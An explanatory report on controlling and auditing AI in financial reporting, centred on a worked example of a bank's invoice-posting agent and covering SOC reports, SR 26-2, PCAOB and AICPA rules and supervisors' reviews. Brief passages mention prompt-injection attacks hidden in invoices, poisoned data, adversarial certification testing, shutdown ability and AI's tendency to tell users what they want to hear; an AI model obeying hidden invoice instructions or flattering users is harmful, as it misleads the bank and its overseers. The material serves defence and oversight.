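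Some SOC reports are also poor. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes accountants' worries about vendors that promise faster, cheaper reports. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is watching for SOC 2 engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. A copied report on an AI supplier would probably omit the model, so the bank should at least check that the system description includes the model.

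### What the AICPA is changing

Bacudo reports that the AICPA has issued guidance on how a supplier's use of AI may affect SOC 1 and SOC 2 engagements. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, which announces a training session on the changes, lists issues for auditors, including when AI is relevant to customers' financial reporting controls, how the supplier describes it, whether the audit team is competent to examine it, and how the supplier monitors the model's reliability. For example, a model that chose each employee's tax code would matter for a payroll firm's SOC 1 report, but a chatbot for staff questions would hardly matter.

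The AICPA has also proposed new criteria for SOC 2. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that they would add "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned data, training data and automated decisions. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors could adopt them earlier. In November, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported a separate consultation on how suppliers describe their systems. Better monitoring by the supplier would help the bank, but the bank would still have to find out how well the model handles the bank's invoices.

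A newer kind of certificate is based on direct tests of an AI agent's behaviour. Certification under one such standard, AIUC-1, involves thousands of adversarial scenarios, with tests at least quarterly, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to audit firms, already had a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Quarterly tests suit a changing model better than an annual report does. But testing whether an agent resists an attack hidden in an invoice doesn't show whether it posts ordinary invoices to the right account.

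According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is piloting a certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1. It expects a full launch in early 2027. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that new certifications start as claims and gain credibility only through repeated scrutiny.

### What SR 26-2 expects for models a bank buys

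In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and other agencies expect a bank to validate a vendor's product, or hire an outside party to do so, even if the vendor keeps its code and data secret. This includes understanding the product's design, development data and performance, monitoring it, and comparing its output with real outcomes. If the bank customises the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

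If the bank had bought its credit score instead of building it, it could still compare predictions with outcomes, because that requires only the scores and the repayment records. Suppose the score predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 300 occur. If defaults were independent, chance would usually move the number by only about 14 either way (√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)), so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The bank could then add a correction, which the agencies call an overlay, without seeing the code.

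The bank still needs to understand the model's design, because outcomes reflect only conditions that have already occurred. The vendor can disclose whether its data include a recession without handing over the data. The bank can also raise an applicant's income, keep everything else the same, and check whether the score changes sensibly. Or it can compare the model with another one, which the agencies suggest may be more practical than studying a model's theory.

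The same method suits the invoice agent, although SR 26-2 does not cover the agent. An accountant can work out the right treatment of an invoice in minutes, whereas the bank has to wait a year or more to see which loans default. The instructions and threshold are the bank's customisation, and a rule that sends software invoices to clerks does much the same job as an overlay.

Testing a model on the bank's private invoices has another advantage over relying on the test scores that suppliers publish. The supplier withholds its training data, so the bank can't tell whether the model saw the public test questions during training. The model is unlikely to have seen the bank's invoices, unless the bank allowed the supplier to train on them.

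### One supplier update, step by step

Suppose the supplier announces a new version on 1 March and says it will switch off the old one on 30 April, giving the bank the 60 days' notice its contract requires. Emett and colleagues suggest that companies may need such notice requirements, or independent verification, for supplier changes. The bank has also pinned the old version, meaning its agent requests that dated version by name, so nothing changes on 1 March. Some suppliers don't document a way to pin a version.

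The bank first looks up every process that uses the old version. It then runs both versions on its 10,000 past invoices with known answers. The old version gets 480 wrong and the new one gets 400, so the supplier can truthfully call the new version better, but the results that matter for the control are less favorable.

| | Old version, threshold 0.95 | New version, threshold 0.95 | New version, threshold 0.98 |
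|---|---|---|---|
| Past invoices it would post without review | 8,000 | 9,200 | 8,300 |
| Wrong postings among those | 80 | 184 | 66 |
| Wrong postings a year that no clerk sees | 1,600 | 3,680 | 1,320 |
| Invoices for clerks to review each day | 160 | 64 | 136 |

The new version makes fewer mistakes but gives higher confidence scores to the ones it makes. If the bank had not pinned the model version, the first sign of the change would have been a fall in the clerks' queue from 160 invoices a day to 64, which a manager might well have welcomed. The bank raises the confidence threshold to 0.98, with the usual joint approval.

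For the next two weeks, the old version keeps posting invoices while the new one only records what it would have done. The two disagree on 120 of 8,000 invoices, and clerks find that the new version has treated 40 credit notes as bills. The earlier test missed this because the past invoices contained hardly any credit notes. The bank adds a fixed rule for credit notes and switches to the new version on 6 April.

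The bank can still return to the old model until 30 April. It has to restore the old model, instructions and threshold together, because combining the new model with the old threshold would give the worst results in the table. Rolling back does not remove entries already posted to the ledger. If someone finds a fault after three days, about 2,000 entries need checking, and the bank can identify them only if its log records which version made each one.

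The bank cannot use the old model after 30 April, so its fallback is then either a different model it has already tested or clerks. The notice period matters because the bank's tests, approvals and parallel run took five weeks. If the supplier had given two weeks' notice, the bank would have had to choose between an untested model and no agent. Pinning also has a drawback, because an old version keeps any weakness to hidden instructions that the new one has fixed.

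### AI that arrives inside accounting software

Unlike the bank, which knows it rents a language model, many companies will get one through an update to accounting software they already use, and may not realize it. Emett and colleagues warn that buying AI from a vendor, including AI "embedded in an application", limits a company's view of training data, model updates and the controls behind them.

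Suppose the bank's payment software blocks any payment without a matching order, and the auditor tested that rule once and has relied on it for years. The vendor then adds a feature that matches an invoice with no order number to the most likely order. A duplicate bill for 12 laptops might now be matched to another department's open order and paid. The automated control now depends on a guess, so the auditor's old baseline no longer applies. The vendor's latest SOC 1 report may describe the software as it was before the update.

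The bank can keep new AI features off until someone has assessed them, and limit who may switch them on. An accounts payable manager whose queue would shrink shouldn't have that permission. If the vendor doesn't let the bank keep a feature off, the bank can add a fixed check after it, such as rejecting a second invoice from the same supplier with the same amount and date. A small company with no IT department is less able to do this, but it can still check a sample of postings after each major update. Checking 59 postings at five minutes each takes about five hours.

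### When many companies use the same few models

The bank has become dependent on the supplier's service. If the service fails for five days, 4,000 invoices pile up. Two clerks who together normally review 160 a day would need 25 working days to clear them, even if reading an invoice from scratch were as quick as reviewing the agent's work and no new invoices arrived.

A second supplier would solve most of that problem, but the company would have to test two models after every change. It would help less with wrong judgments, because leading models from different companies often make the same ones.

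SR 26-2's advice on models that could fail together concerns the models inside one bank. Suppose a supplier updates a model that 20 banks use, and the update causes the same misbooking at all of them. Each auditor sees one bank's error, and nobody is in a position to notice that all 20 have overstated their expenses in the same quarter. But any of the 20 might spot the fault and report it to the supplier, which could then warn the others. A bank can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give such warnings.

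Dependence on a single model can also be hard to see. If the bank buys AI tools from three companies that all rent the same model, its list of suppliers shows no concentration, so the bank has to ask each company which model its tool uses.

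## What evidence external auditors can rely on

The bank's managers have to vouch for controls that run on a supplier's model. The external auditor's task is easier in one respect, because the auditor can usually tell from the invoice and contract whether $30,000 belongs in December's expenses, without knowing how the agent reached its answer. It is harder for the auditor to know which records the agent has already altered, and how much other audit work they can skip by relying on the agent's controls.

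### Finding the AI and following an invoice

Bacudo reports that the AICPA advises auditors to find out at the start how much of a company's financial reporting depends on AI, including AI that other departments use. At the example bank, the head of accounts payable will mention the invoice agent, but perhaps nobody will mention that the warehouse uses another AI tool to read delivery notes, even though the agent matches invoices against those records. The auditor can also search the ledger for entries made under software accounts and check the bank's payments for technology suppliers the managers left out.

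PCAOB standards already require auditors to understand how a company initiates, authorises, processes, records and reports its transactions. For the agent, this means finding out which versions ran during the year, what they could post without a clerk, and what happened to the original documents. Supplier invoices, supplier statements of amounts owed and payment records originate outside the agent, while the extracted amount, the match score and the written reason for a posting come from the agent itself. If the auditor checks a posting against the agent's summary of the invoice, the two will agree even when both are wrong.

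A bank can lose outside evidence without noticing. For example, if it lets the agent write delivery records from loading-bay photographs, an auditor who compares invoices with deliveries is comparing two outputs of the same model.

### When relying on controls costs more than testing the invoices

Auditors can test the figures in the accounts directly, or test the controls and then do less direct testing, but they can't skip direct testing of an important account. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* requires procedures that respond to the risk of material misstatement, and more persuasive evidence when that risk is higher.

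Suppose the auditor wants 95 percent confidence that the year's $800 million of postings contain less than $24 million of errors, which leaves room below the $40 million threshold for errors elsewhere in the accounts. The limit is 3 percent of the total, so if the auditor picks invoices in proportion to their value, a sample of 99 with no errors is enough (ln 0.05 / ln 0.97). If the controls worked all year, the auditor might accept 70 percent confidence from the invoices, and 40 are enough. Relying on the controls therefore means checking 59 fewer invoices, or about 20 hours less work at 20 minutes each.

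The auditor gets that saving only by testing the agent. By the earlier formula, 59 postings without an error support a failure rate of at most 5 percent, so the auditor needs 236 to cover each of the year's four versions of the model. The auditor would also check the approvals and test results for the year's 16 changes, which might take two hours each.

| | Test the invoices only | Rely on the agent's controls |
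|---|---|---|
| Invoices tested to check the balance | 99 | 40 |
| Postings tested to check the controls | 0 | 236 |
| Changes reviewed | 0 | 16 |
| Hours | 33 | 124 |

The real difference is probably larger. If the agent gets 1 percent of its postings wrong, a sample of 59 has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one error, in which case the auditor will have to test more.

The bank's auditor can't ignore the controls, because the bank also needs an opinion on them. But that opinion concerns year end, and an auditor may choose not to rely on the controls when auditing the accounts. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 5* (now AS 2201) allows this, particularly for smaller and less complex companies. The control tests then serve mainly the year-end opinion, so the auditor can concentrate on the version in use at that date. With 59 of that version's postings and the approvals behind it, the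 total comes to about 55 hours, still less than half of 124. At a smaller listed company that is exempt from the attestation, the auditor could skip the control tests, and those 99 invoices might be the only outside check on the agent.

Relying on the controls is worthwhile if the bank keeps the same model version and instructions all year, because the auditor must test those controls for the year-end opinion anyway. It is also worthwhile for the fixed code that compares amounts with purchase orders, which the auditor can test once and then benchmark. For this bank, the auditor could sensibly rely on that code for amounts and currencies and concentrate direct testing on questions of judgment, such as whether a software contract creates an asset.

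Auditors must sometimes test controls because they have no independent evidence to check transactions against. For example, if an AI agent refunds overdraft fees based on online chats and saves only its decisions, the auditor has nothing else to compare the refunds with. If the controls turn out to be weak, sampling more of the agent's decisions won't help.

### What one wrong invoice means

If one of the 99 invoices is entirely wrong, the highest plausible total error rises from $24 million to about $38 million. An auditor might treat a clerk's mistake as isolated and test more invoices at random, but if an agent made the mistake, it is better to identify the type of invoice and examine others like it. If it was a software contract, the auditor would check all the year's software invoices and find the $48 million error from the earlier example. The bank could correct the accounts before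 publishing them, but it would still have to explain a material weakness.

Testing posted invoices also can't reveal the ones the agent never posted. An invoice the agent lost leaves no score or log entry to sample, but the supplier will still expect payment. To find these invoices, the auditor has to trace January's payments and suppliers' statements back to December's ledger.

### Documents that have passed through the bank's systems

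The 99 invoices are good evidence only if they are the ones the suppliers sent. The bank provides them as electronic files, which an employee or software could have altered first. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, addresses this risk for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first calendar-year audits it covers are those for 2026.

The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) reproduces the paragraph, which requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it. The auditor must then test either the information for changes or the controls over it. The Board also said it would not treat the lack of a test as a violation if there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable.

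The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025), published that October, includes a case much like the example bank's. An auditor is testing low-risk operating expenses made up of many small purchases, and the company stores vendors' PDF invoices exactly as they arrive, so the auditor does not need to test the files separately. The example bank could probably use the same reasoning as long as its agent only reads the files, but the reasoning fails if the agent also splits combined invoices or corrects currency codes in the stored copies.

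Another example shows that auditors who want to analyse every transaction still have to test the data they use. A company receives data on its cash receipts through an automated feed from its bank and converts it into its own format, so the auditor has to compare some of the receipts with bank statements or test the controls over the conversion. At the example bank, an auditor who wants to analyse all 200,000 invoices by computer will ask for the agent's table of extracted amounts, suppliers and dates. The auditor has to test that table, whether it counts as outside information the bank has processed or as information the bank has produced. The simple way is to compare a sample with the original PDFs. Testing the controls over extraction instead raises the problem of the four versions again.

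In the remaining example, the auditor compares a company's tax rates with those on the tax authorities' websites, which checks both the calculation and the reliability of the file. The equivalent for the bank is to ask a supplier directly what the bank owes it, so that the answer never passes through the bank.

Paragraph .10A deals with changes the company makes, so it does not cover an invoice that was forged before the bank received it, even if the bank preserves it perfectly. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, since renumbered AS 1105, does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires them to do more when something suggests a forgery. Image software can now produce convincing invoices in seconds, so a clean-looking PDF deserves less weight than it did, and a reply from the supplier deserves more.

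### The US rules and the UK's approach

The PCAOB has no standard specifically about AI. Paragraph .10A is part of the June 2024 amendments on technology-assisted analysis, which means using software to analyse information in electronic form. The amendments aim to make it less likely that auditors using such tools issue a report without enough evidence (Federal Register, 2024). They cover AI tools only when those tools do this kind of analysis.

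The amendment to AS 2301 could add considerably to the cost of an audit. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, an auditor who uses software to pick out items in a test of details must investigate whether they indicate misstatements or control deficiencies, individually or together. Suppose the software compares all 200,000 postings with purchase orders and flags 1 percent of them. Investigating 2,000 items at ten minutes each takes 333 hours, ten times as long as testing 99 invoices. Many may share a cause, such as rounding, which would shorten the work. The auditor could also set narrower criteria, but would then be tempted to narrow them until the list is short, much as the bank's managers are tempted to lower the agent's threshold.

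Audit firms also have firm-wide duties under QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality control standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. It covers the systems a firm uses to keep its audits sound, including its technology. If a firm uses one AI tool to scan journal entries in 500 audits, a bad setting affects all 500, and a partner on one of them would have little chance of noticing. The Board adopted QC 1000 in May 2024 and then reopened it because some of the costs might be unnecessary, according to its request for comment (PCAOB, 2026). The SEC approved the amended version on 2 November 2026.

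In autumn 2026 the PCAOB revised its agenda after asking the public for comments on it for the first time (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input*). The active standard-setting projects concern comfort letters to underwriters, auditor independence, fraud, illegal acts by clients, and companies that may not survive. AI has no project of its own, though the work on fraud may take new technology into account. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page lists planned staff guidance on "super intelligence", the term the OCC also uses for AI. The guidance would cover both companies' use of AI in their reporting and auditors' use of it, but the page gives no date for it.

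The AICPA acted sooner, publishing a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, in October 2026. One part covers companies' AI and the other covers auditors' own. The first part explains how AI differs from ordinary automation and how the accuracy, completeness, diversity, quality, relevance and volume of data affect an AI system's reliability (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). According to Bacudo, the risks identified in the aid are data, models, invented output, explainability and bias. An auditor at the bank could use these risks as a checklist when following an invoice.

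The AICPA plans to expand its practice aid with more detail on how a client's use of AI should change two parts of an audit: judging where the accounts are most likely to be materially wrong, and deciding how far to trust the evidence. This detail would help auditors most, but it hasn't been published yet. Until it is, the aid is more useful for identifying problems with the agent than for deciding how many postings to test. The aid also isn't a binding standard, and the AICPA writes standards for audits of private companies, while the example bank's auditor follows the PCAOB.

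Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which sets audit standards and inspects the largest firms, also did not change its standards, but in June 2025 it published guidance with a worked example of an AI tool in an audit and advice on what to document. American firms have been asking the PCAOB for similar guidance, but by the end of 2025 they had only the .10A examples, none of which involves AI.

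### Auditors' own use of AI

In 2024, PCAOB staff surveyed mostly larger audit firms. Some let employees use generative AI to draft memos and administrative documents, and some had built tools for searching internal guidance, according to the staff's summary, quoted by the accounting news site Going Concern. The firms expected to use AI later for parts of risk assessment and for checking whether a company's disclosures were complete. The AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) reports that research was still by far the most common use among auditors polled at an AICPA conference two years later, and warns of over-reliance and of AI's tendency to give users the answers they want.

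Agents may soon gather more of the evidence. One auditor, quoted by caalley, a website for Indian accountants, expected that agents at her firm could soon fill in a working paper from the client's ledger, send a confirmation request to the client's bank, and compare the reply with the paper. A person would step in if the agent found a discrepancy. This is a good task to start with because the reply comes from outside the client and the agent only has to compare two figures. But a person sees only the discrepancies the agent detects. If the agent misreads a bank balance of $1.3 million as $13 million and the ledger also shows $13 million, it will report no discrepancy and nobody will check the figures.

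An auditor who uses software "remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion", Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor, told Bacudo. Under the practice aid, the partner in charge should understand the tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them and make sure staff use them properly. *False info, real problems* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the largest firms have not solved the problem of invented output. A partner therefore can't treat the firm's approval of a tool as proof that its answers are right.

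Documentation has to let an experienced auditor from outside the engagement understand what the team did and why. CalCPA explains that under the AICPA's standard for private companies, a note that the team used an AI tool is not enough. For a scan of the bank's journal entries, a useful file would record the tool's version and settings, why those settings were reasonable for this client, the data the tool read, the entries it flagged and how the team resolved each group. The conversation with the tool is less important unless a conclusion relies on it.

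There is little evidence on whether AI makes audits better. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used employees' résumés to measure AI staffing at 36 large audit firms. Clients of firms that invested more in AI were less likely to restate their accounts afterwards, by about 5 percent for a typical difference in investment. The result is encouraging, but better-run firms may hire more AI specialists. Restatements are also rare and often come years late, and the data predate generative AI. The firms themselves may not know much more, since the Financial Reporting Council found in a June 2025 review that Britain's six largest audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality.

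### Whether silence helps auditors experiment

American firms mostly assume that existing standards permit AI. CalCPA points out that the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this and offers no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect a firm from criticism. One could defend the PCAOB's position, since a standard written around the drafting and searching that firms reported in 2024 would have given little guidance on agents that send confirmations. The PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis also took effect 18 months after adoption, while a language model may change four times in a year.

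Critics reply that inspections continue whether or not the Board writes rules. The PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a speech by one board member, argued that uncertainty may push firms back to less effective manual methods that feel safer in an inspection. The speaker wanted clear principles, quicker standard-setting with trials before adoption, and inspectors trained to judge AI fairly. Christina Ho, a board member at the time, told finance executives in November 2025 that the regulator had fallen behind, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025).

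Inspections already appear to be setting expectations. CalCPA reports that recent inspection findings on AI concentrate on journal entries, where firms used software to find anomalies without documenting how they had calibrated it, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. It also cites a board member's warning that inspectors might demand that firms "turn over every rock" in documenting a model. If they did, it would be rational for the bank's auditor to test the 99 invoices, even where software could examine all 200,000. CalCPA doesn't identify a particular inspection report, so it is hard to judge how common these findings are. The findings are also fair criticisms under the ordinary documentation rules, since an auditor who can't explain a tool's settings can't explain why it missed something.

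The history of paragraph .10A is better evidence, because the documents are public. When the SEC approved the amendment in August 2024, it encouraged the PCAOB to issue guidance, but none had appeared by July 2025. That month the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, wrote that its private discussions with PCAOB staff about example cases "alone are not enough" and asked for written guidance or amendments open to everyone (CAQ 2025). The Board issued a two-page policy statement two months later. The delay led to little visible experimentation but did lead to private discussions, which favour firms with enough people in Washington to take part.

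Inspection also favors large firms. The PCAOB inspects the firms with the most listed clients every year and most others at least once every three years, so a large firm learns quickly what inspectors will accept, while a small one may not learn until after its tools have changed. CalCPA says the PCAOB's chief auditor is setting up a formal process for consultations on new AI questions. That should help firms that ask, but others will benefit only if the PCAOB publishes the answers.

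In letters to the PCAOB in May 2026, firms asked for more guidance and less attention to paperwork. RSM, a large accounting firm, wanted inspectors to assess whether auditors "exercised sound judgment in critical areas", and the Texas Society of CPAs proposed a rapid-response group, as Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports. None of these requests depends on the PCAOB staying silent, which weakens the idea that its silence is a favour to firms, although firms would prefer guidance that protects them to inspections that might not.

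Investors also want the Board to act, but their priorities differ. *CII Comments on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (Lynn, 2026) reports that the Council of Institutional Investors supports continued work on whether AI calls for guidance or new standards. Jen Sisson, a member of the Board's investor advisory group, has said that AI will change "the mechanics of how audits get done". In its own letter, the advisory group asked the Board to focus on the highest risks, which Bloomberg Law reports include auditors based in China and the growth of private capital. Investors have good reason to care whether anyone found the $48 million, but none to care whether the bank's auditor used a sample or a model.

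An easy improvement would be for the PCAOB to publish what its inspectors see. MindBridge, which sells audit software and would gain from clearer rules, suggested that the PCAOB release anonymous, combined data on the technology-assisted procedures its inspectors observe and the deficiencies they find. The investor advisory group proposed an AI search tool for the existing public inspection reports. Either would let every firm learn from findings about individual audits.

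The planned staff guidance could settle more if it answers the questions that determine how much work a firm does. For the bank's audit, these include how far the auditor can sort 2,000 flagged entries by cause instead of opening each one, and whether tests of one version of an agent count towards the next version. Staff guidance is not a rule, and the .10A examples carry a notice that the Board has not approved them. But firms would probably follow the guidance closely, as banks followed SR 11-7, so a long list of suggested documents could discourage useful tools as much as the lack of guidance has.

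## What supervisors have found inside firms

Bank examiners, insurance commissioners and securities regulators can ask for records that investors and customers never see, so their reviews are the best outside test of whether firms control AI well without rules specific to AI. US supervisors have published many of the questions they ask firms but almost none of the answers. Most of the published findings come from Britain, Australia, Singapore and Switzerland, and most date from late 2024.

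### What federal examiners ask

On 12 June 2026, eight weeks after SR 26-2 left out generative AI, Reuters reported that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI during routine examinations. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The examiners asked about controls, client data, governance, suppliers and plans for a failure. They particularly wanted to know three things:

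- whether an AI system can reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits
- whether the bank can shut it down
- whether suppliers and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards

The first of these is harder to answer than it looks because it includes what an agent can infer. The example bank's invoice agent is permitted to read only invoices. If a law firm and an investment bank both start billing for work on the same unnamed project, the agent has enough information to infer that the example bank is planning an acquisition. A list of access permissions would not show this, so the bank would have to test what the agent can infer and check who can ask it questions.

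According to the Reuters report, the examiners asked the questions only to deepen the regulators' understanding. The questions show what worries the regulators, but not how many banks gave good answers.

*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), citing six people familiar with the matter, reports that regulators were asking new questions by October. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, fearing that AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

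Neither report includes a question about how often an AI system is wrong. A bank with a good shutdown procedure and recovery plan could still book $48 million of software to the wrong account.

The Government Accountability Office wrote in May 2025 that regulators oversee AI mainly through existing law and risk-based examinations, and that some had already carried out examinations focused on AI. Results for individual banks are confidential, and a bank may not publish even a favourable report without its supervisor's permission.

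A count of formal findings would not settle the question either. Under the 2026 joint rule on unsafe practices, a bank that receives a matter requiring attention must correct the problem and present it to its board. Forvis Mazars explains that the standard for these findings is lower than the "likely" harm needed to call a practice unsafe, so examiners can act earlier. But the Senate critic quoted by Law360 thinks recent policies have raised the threshold for criticism. A fall in findings next year could therefore mean that banks had improved or that examiners needed stronger grounds to object.

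### The state supervisors' guide

State regulators have been more open about their methods. On 16 September 2026 their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), released a resource to help examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. The resource covers the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

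Suppose an examiner asks a bank who can change its AI agent's instructions, and the bank names one manager. The examiner can check that answer against the change log. If the log shows that three analysts rewrote the instructions in May, the answer was wrong. Risk tiers help the examiner decide where this kind of checking is worth the time. An examiner might accept the bank's word about a tool that drafts emails but ask for the log of one that moves money.

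State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, Pape writes. These banks range from small local banks to global institutions, according to CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). SR 26-2 is "most relevant" to banks above $30 billion, so the state guide covers many of the banks for which the federal guidance is least relevant. The state guide does not cover the example bank, which the OCC examines.

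Community banks are just starting to use AI tools that summarise emails and draft documents, Lauck told Independent Banker, a trade magazine. Lauck said some also use AI to automate file maintenance reports, which list every change to the data in customers' files.

That second use deserves more attention than it seems to. Staff read a file maintenance report to catch, for example, an employee who has changed a customer's address to intercept a new card. If the bank makes 500 such changes a day and the AI leaves 1 percent of them out of the report, five changes a day go unreviewed, and staff can't tell because the report is the only list they see. In COSO's terms the bank relies on the AI, but an examiner who sorted tools by how much they can do on their own might put this one in the lowest tier because it only writes a report.

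State supervision of AI is becoming routine. In January, the Michigan Department of Insurance and Financial Services (2026) told the firms it regulates that decisions made with AI must comply with existing law, and described the documents it might request in an examination. By November, regulators in several states were giving banks and nonbanks more concrete expectations for documenting AI, managing its risks and protecting consumers, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). The states are doing this without a comprehensive federal rule (PYMNTS, *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight*, 2026).

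The guide is less than three months old, so it can't yet be used to judge how well state banks control AI. Part of the method is also private, since examiners have to log in on CSBS's *Supervisory Resources* page for sensitive or confidential tools.

### The insurance commissioners' trial

Insurance supervisors have tried out their questions on companies. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) developed a tool with four sets of questions, or exhibits. Exhibit A covers how much AI an insurer uses, B its governance, C its high-risk models and D the data they use. An examiner can stop early if the first answers show that the insurer's AI use is limited or low-risk. NAIC lets an insurer that has answered one state refer other states to that answer.

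The answers are meant to guide the rest of the examination, including which further tests to run and when, rather than serve as a grade.

NAIC rewrote parts of exhibit C using feedback from the pilot. The exhibit now has separate questions on a model's risks and its limitations, and more questions on how the insurer developed the model. Another revision adds questions on materiality and on how the insurer oversees third-party models. SR 26-2 leaves banks the most judgment on those same two points.

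The materiality question matters because exhibit C depends on insurers' own ratings. Suppose an insurer has 40 models and rates three of them as high-risk, so the examiner sees details of only those three. A fourth model sets what 8,000 customers in one state pay for cover. They account for a tiny share of the insurer's premiums, and the insurer rates the model low-risk. The examiner will learn of it only by asking how the insurer decided which models were high-risk.

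Supervisors and insurers disagree about the tool. In draft minutes among NAIC (2026) working group papers, a participant named Crockett called the pilot effective because the states had stayed engaged and worked closely together, which are reasons about the process. In comments collected by NAIC, insurers' trade groups were less happy with an earlier version, and one asked for exhibit D, which contains the data questions, to be removed entirely as an overly burdensome manual exercise. The objection has some force, but an examiner also learns something about an insurer's records when the insurer can't easily list the data behind its models.

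### What foreign supervisors published

Four foreign reviews came out between October and December 2024. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services and markets, published *Beware the gap*. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. MAS published *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, and FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, published *Governance and risk management when using artificial intelligence*.

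| Review | Firms | Method | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIC | 23 licensed banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms | Review of 624 uses of AI and the policies behind them | Names of the firms |
| Bank of England and FCA | 118 firms, including banks, insurers and fund managers | Questionnaire | Individual firms' answers |
| MAS | A selection of banks | Thematic review of model risk practice in mid-2024 | Names of the banks |
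| FINMA | Swiss firms under its supervision | Observations from ongoing supervision | Names of the firms |

In the British survey, which gives the fullest numbers, three quarters of firms already used AI, and 84 percent had someone accountable for their approach to it. But only 34 percent said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46 percent had a partial understanding, largely because other companies had built the models. If both percentages refer to the same group of firms, at least 30 percent had an accountable person but only a partial understanding (84 + 46 − 100). This matters because effective challenge requires competence as well as authority.

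Most firms in the survey also named three or more accountable people or bodies. A bank may sensibly want one person to answer for the model and another for the data, but the main reason to name an owner is so that somebody can stop the system without first consulting others.

ASIC found wider gaps. Just over half of the 23 firms had a policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and fewer had rules on telling consumers about AI. ASIC sorted the firms into three groups. The least mature had not thought about AI governance, the largest group spread the work across existing risk and compliance frameworks, and the most mature had a central strategy for AI. One firm used a supplier's "black box" credit model and could not explain which variables drove an applicant's score.

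MAS's paper is more favourable. The banks it reviewed kept inventories of their AI, rated each use by its impact, its complexity and how far they relied on it, and generally sent riskier systems to independent reviewers before launch. Many still used generative AI only to help staff. Banks in Singapore had no binding AI-specific rules in 2024, so the paper is the best evidence in the four reviews that large banks can extend their existing practice to AI. However, MAS wrote it mainly to share good practices, so it probably leaves out most of the bad ones.

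FINMA found firms concentrating on data protection and paying less attention to whether models were accurate, stable, unbiased and explainable. The example bank would have the same problem if it strictly prohibited sending suppliers' bank details to the model's developer but had never measured how many invoices the agent got wrong.

### Where the reviews agree

Supplier oversight is the most consistent weakness. A third of the AI uses in the British survey came from third parties, up from 17 percent in 2022, and the three largest model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of all the model suppliers firms named. In ASIC's sample, third parties had developed the models behind 30 percent of uses. Federal examiners ask about suppliers' subcontractors, and insurance commissioners added a question on third-party models after their trial. Investment firms seem to have the same problem. Shaw writes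 in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (2026) that few firms have clear policies on human oversight or on how suppliers should handle cybersecurity. The article is advice to financial advisers, so it carries less weight than a supervisor's review.

The banks in MAS's review kept inventories of their AI tools, but FINMA noticed that some firms defined AI narrowly and that staff used it in many separate departments, which made a complete list hard to keep. Almost every other control depends on the list, because a bank can't assign an owner, a validator or a risk rating to a tool it doesn't know it has.

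Validation is more uneven. Banks have had validators for their lending models for years, and MAS found them applying the same practices to AI. The evidence is weaker outside large banks. None of the four reviews measures whether validators found the errors, and supervisors can check that a validation report exists far more easily than they can check that it is correct.

### Why the reviews conflict

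MAS and ASIC reached different impressions of whether existing practice covers AI, partly because they looked at different firms. MAS, whose impression was more favourable, chose banks, which already had model risk departments. ASIC's 23 firms included financial advisers and lenders that may never have employed a validator. Taken together, the findings suggest that existing practice helps firms that have it.

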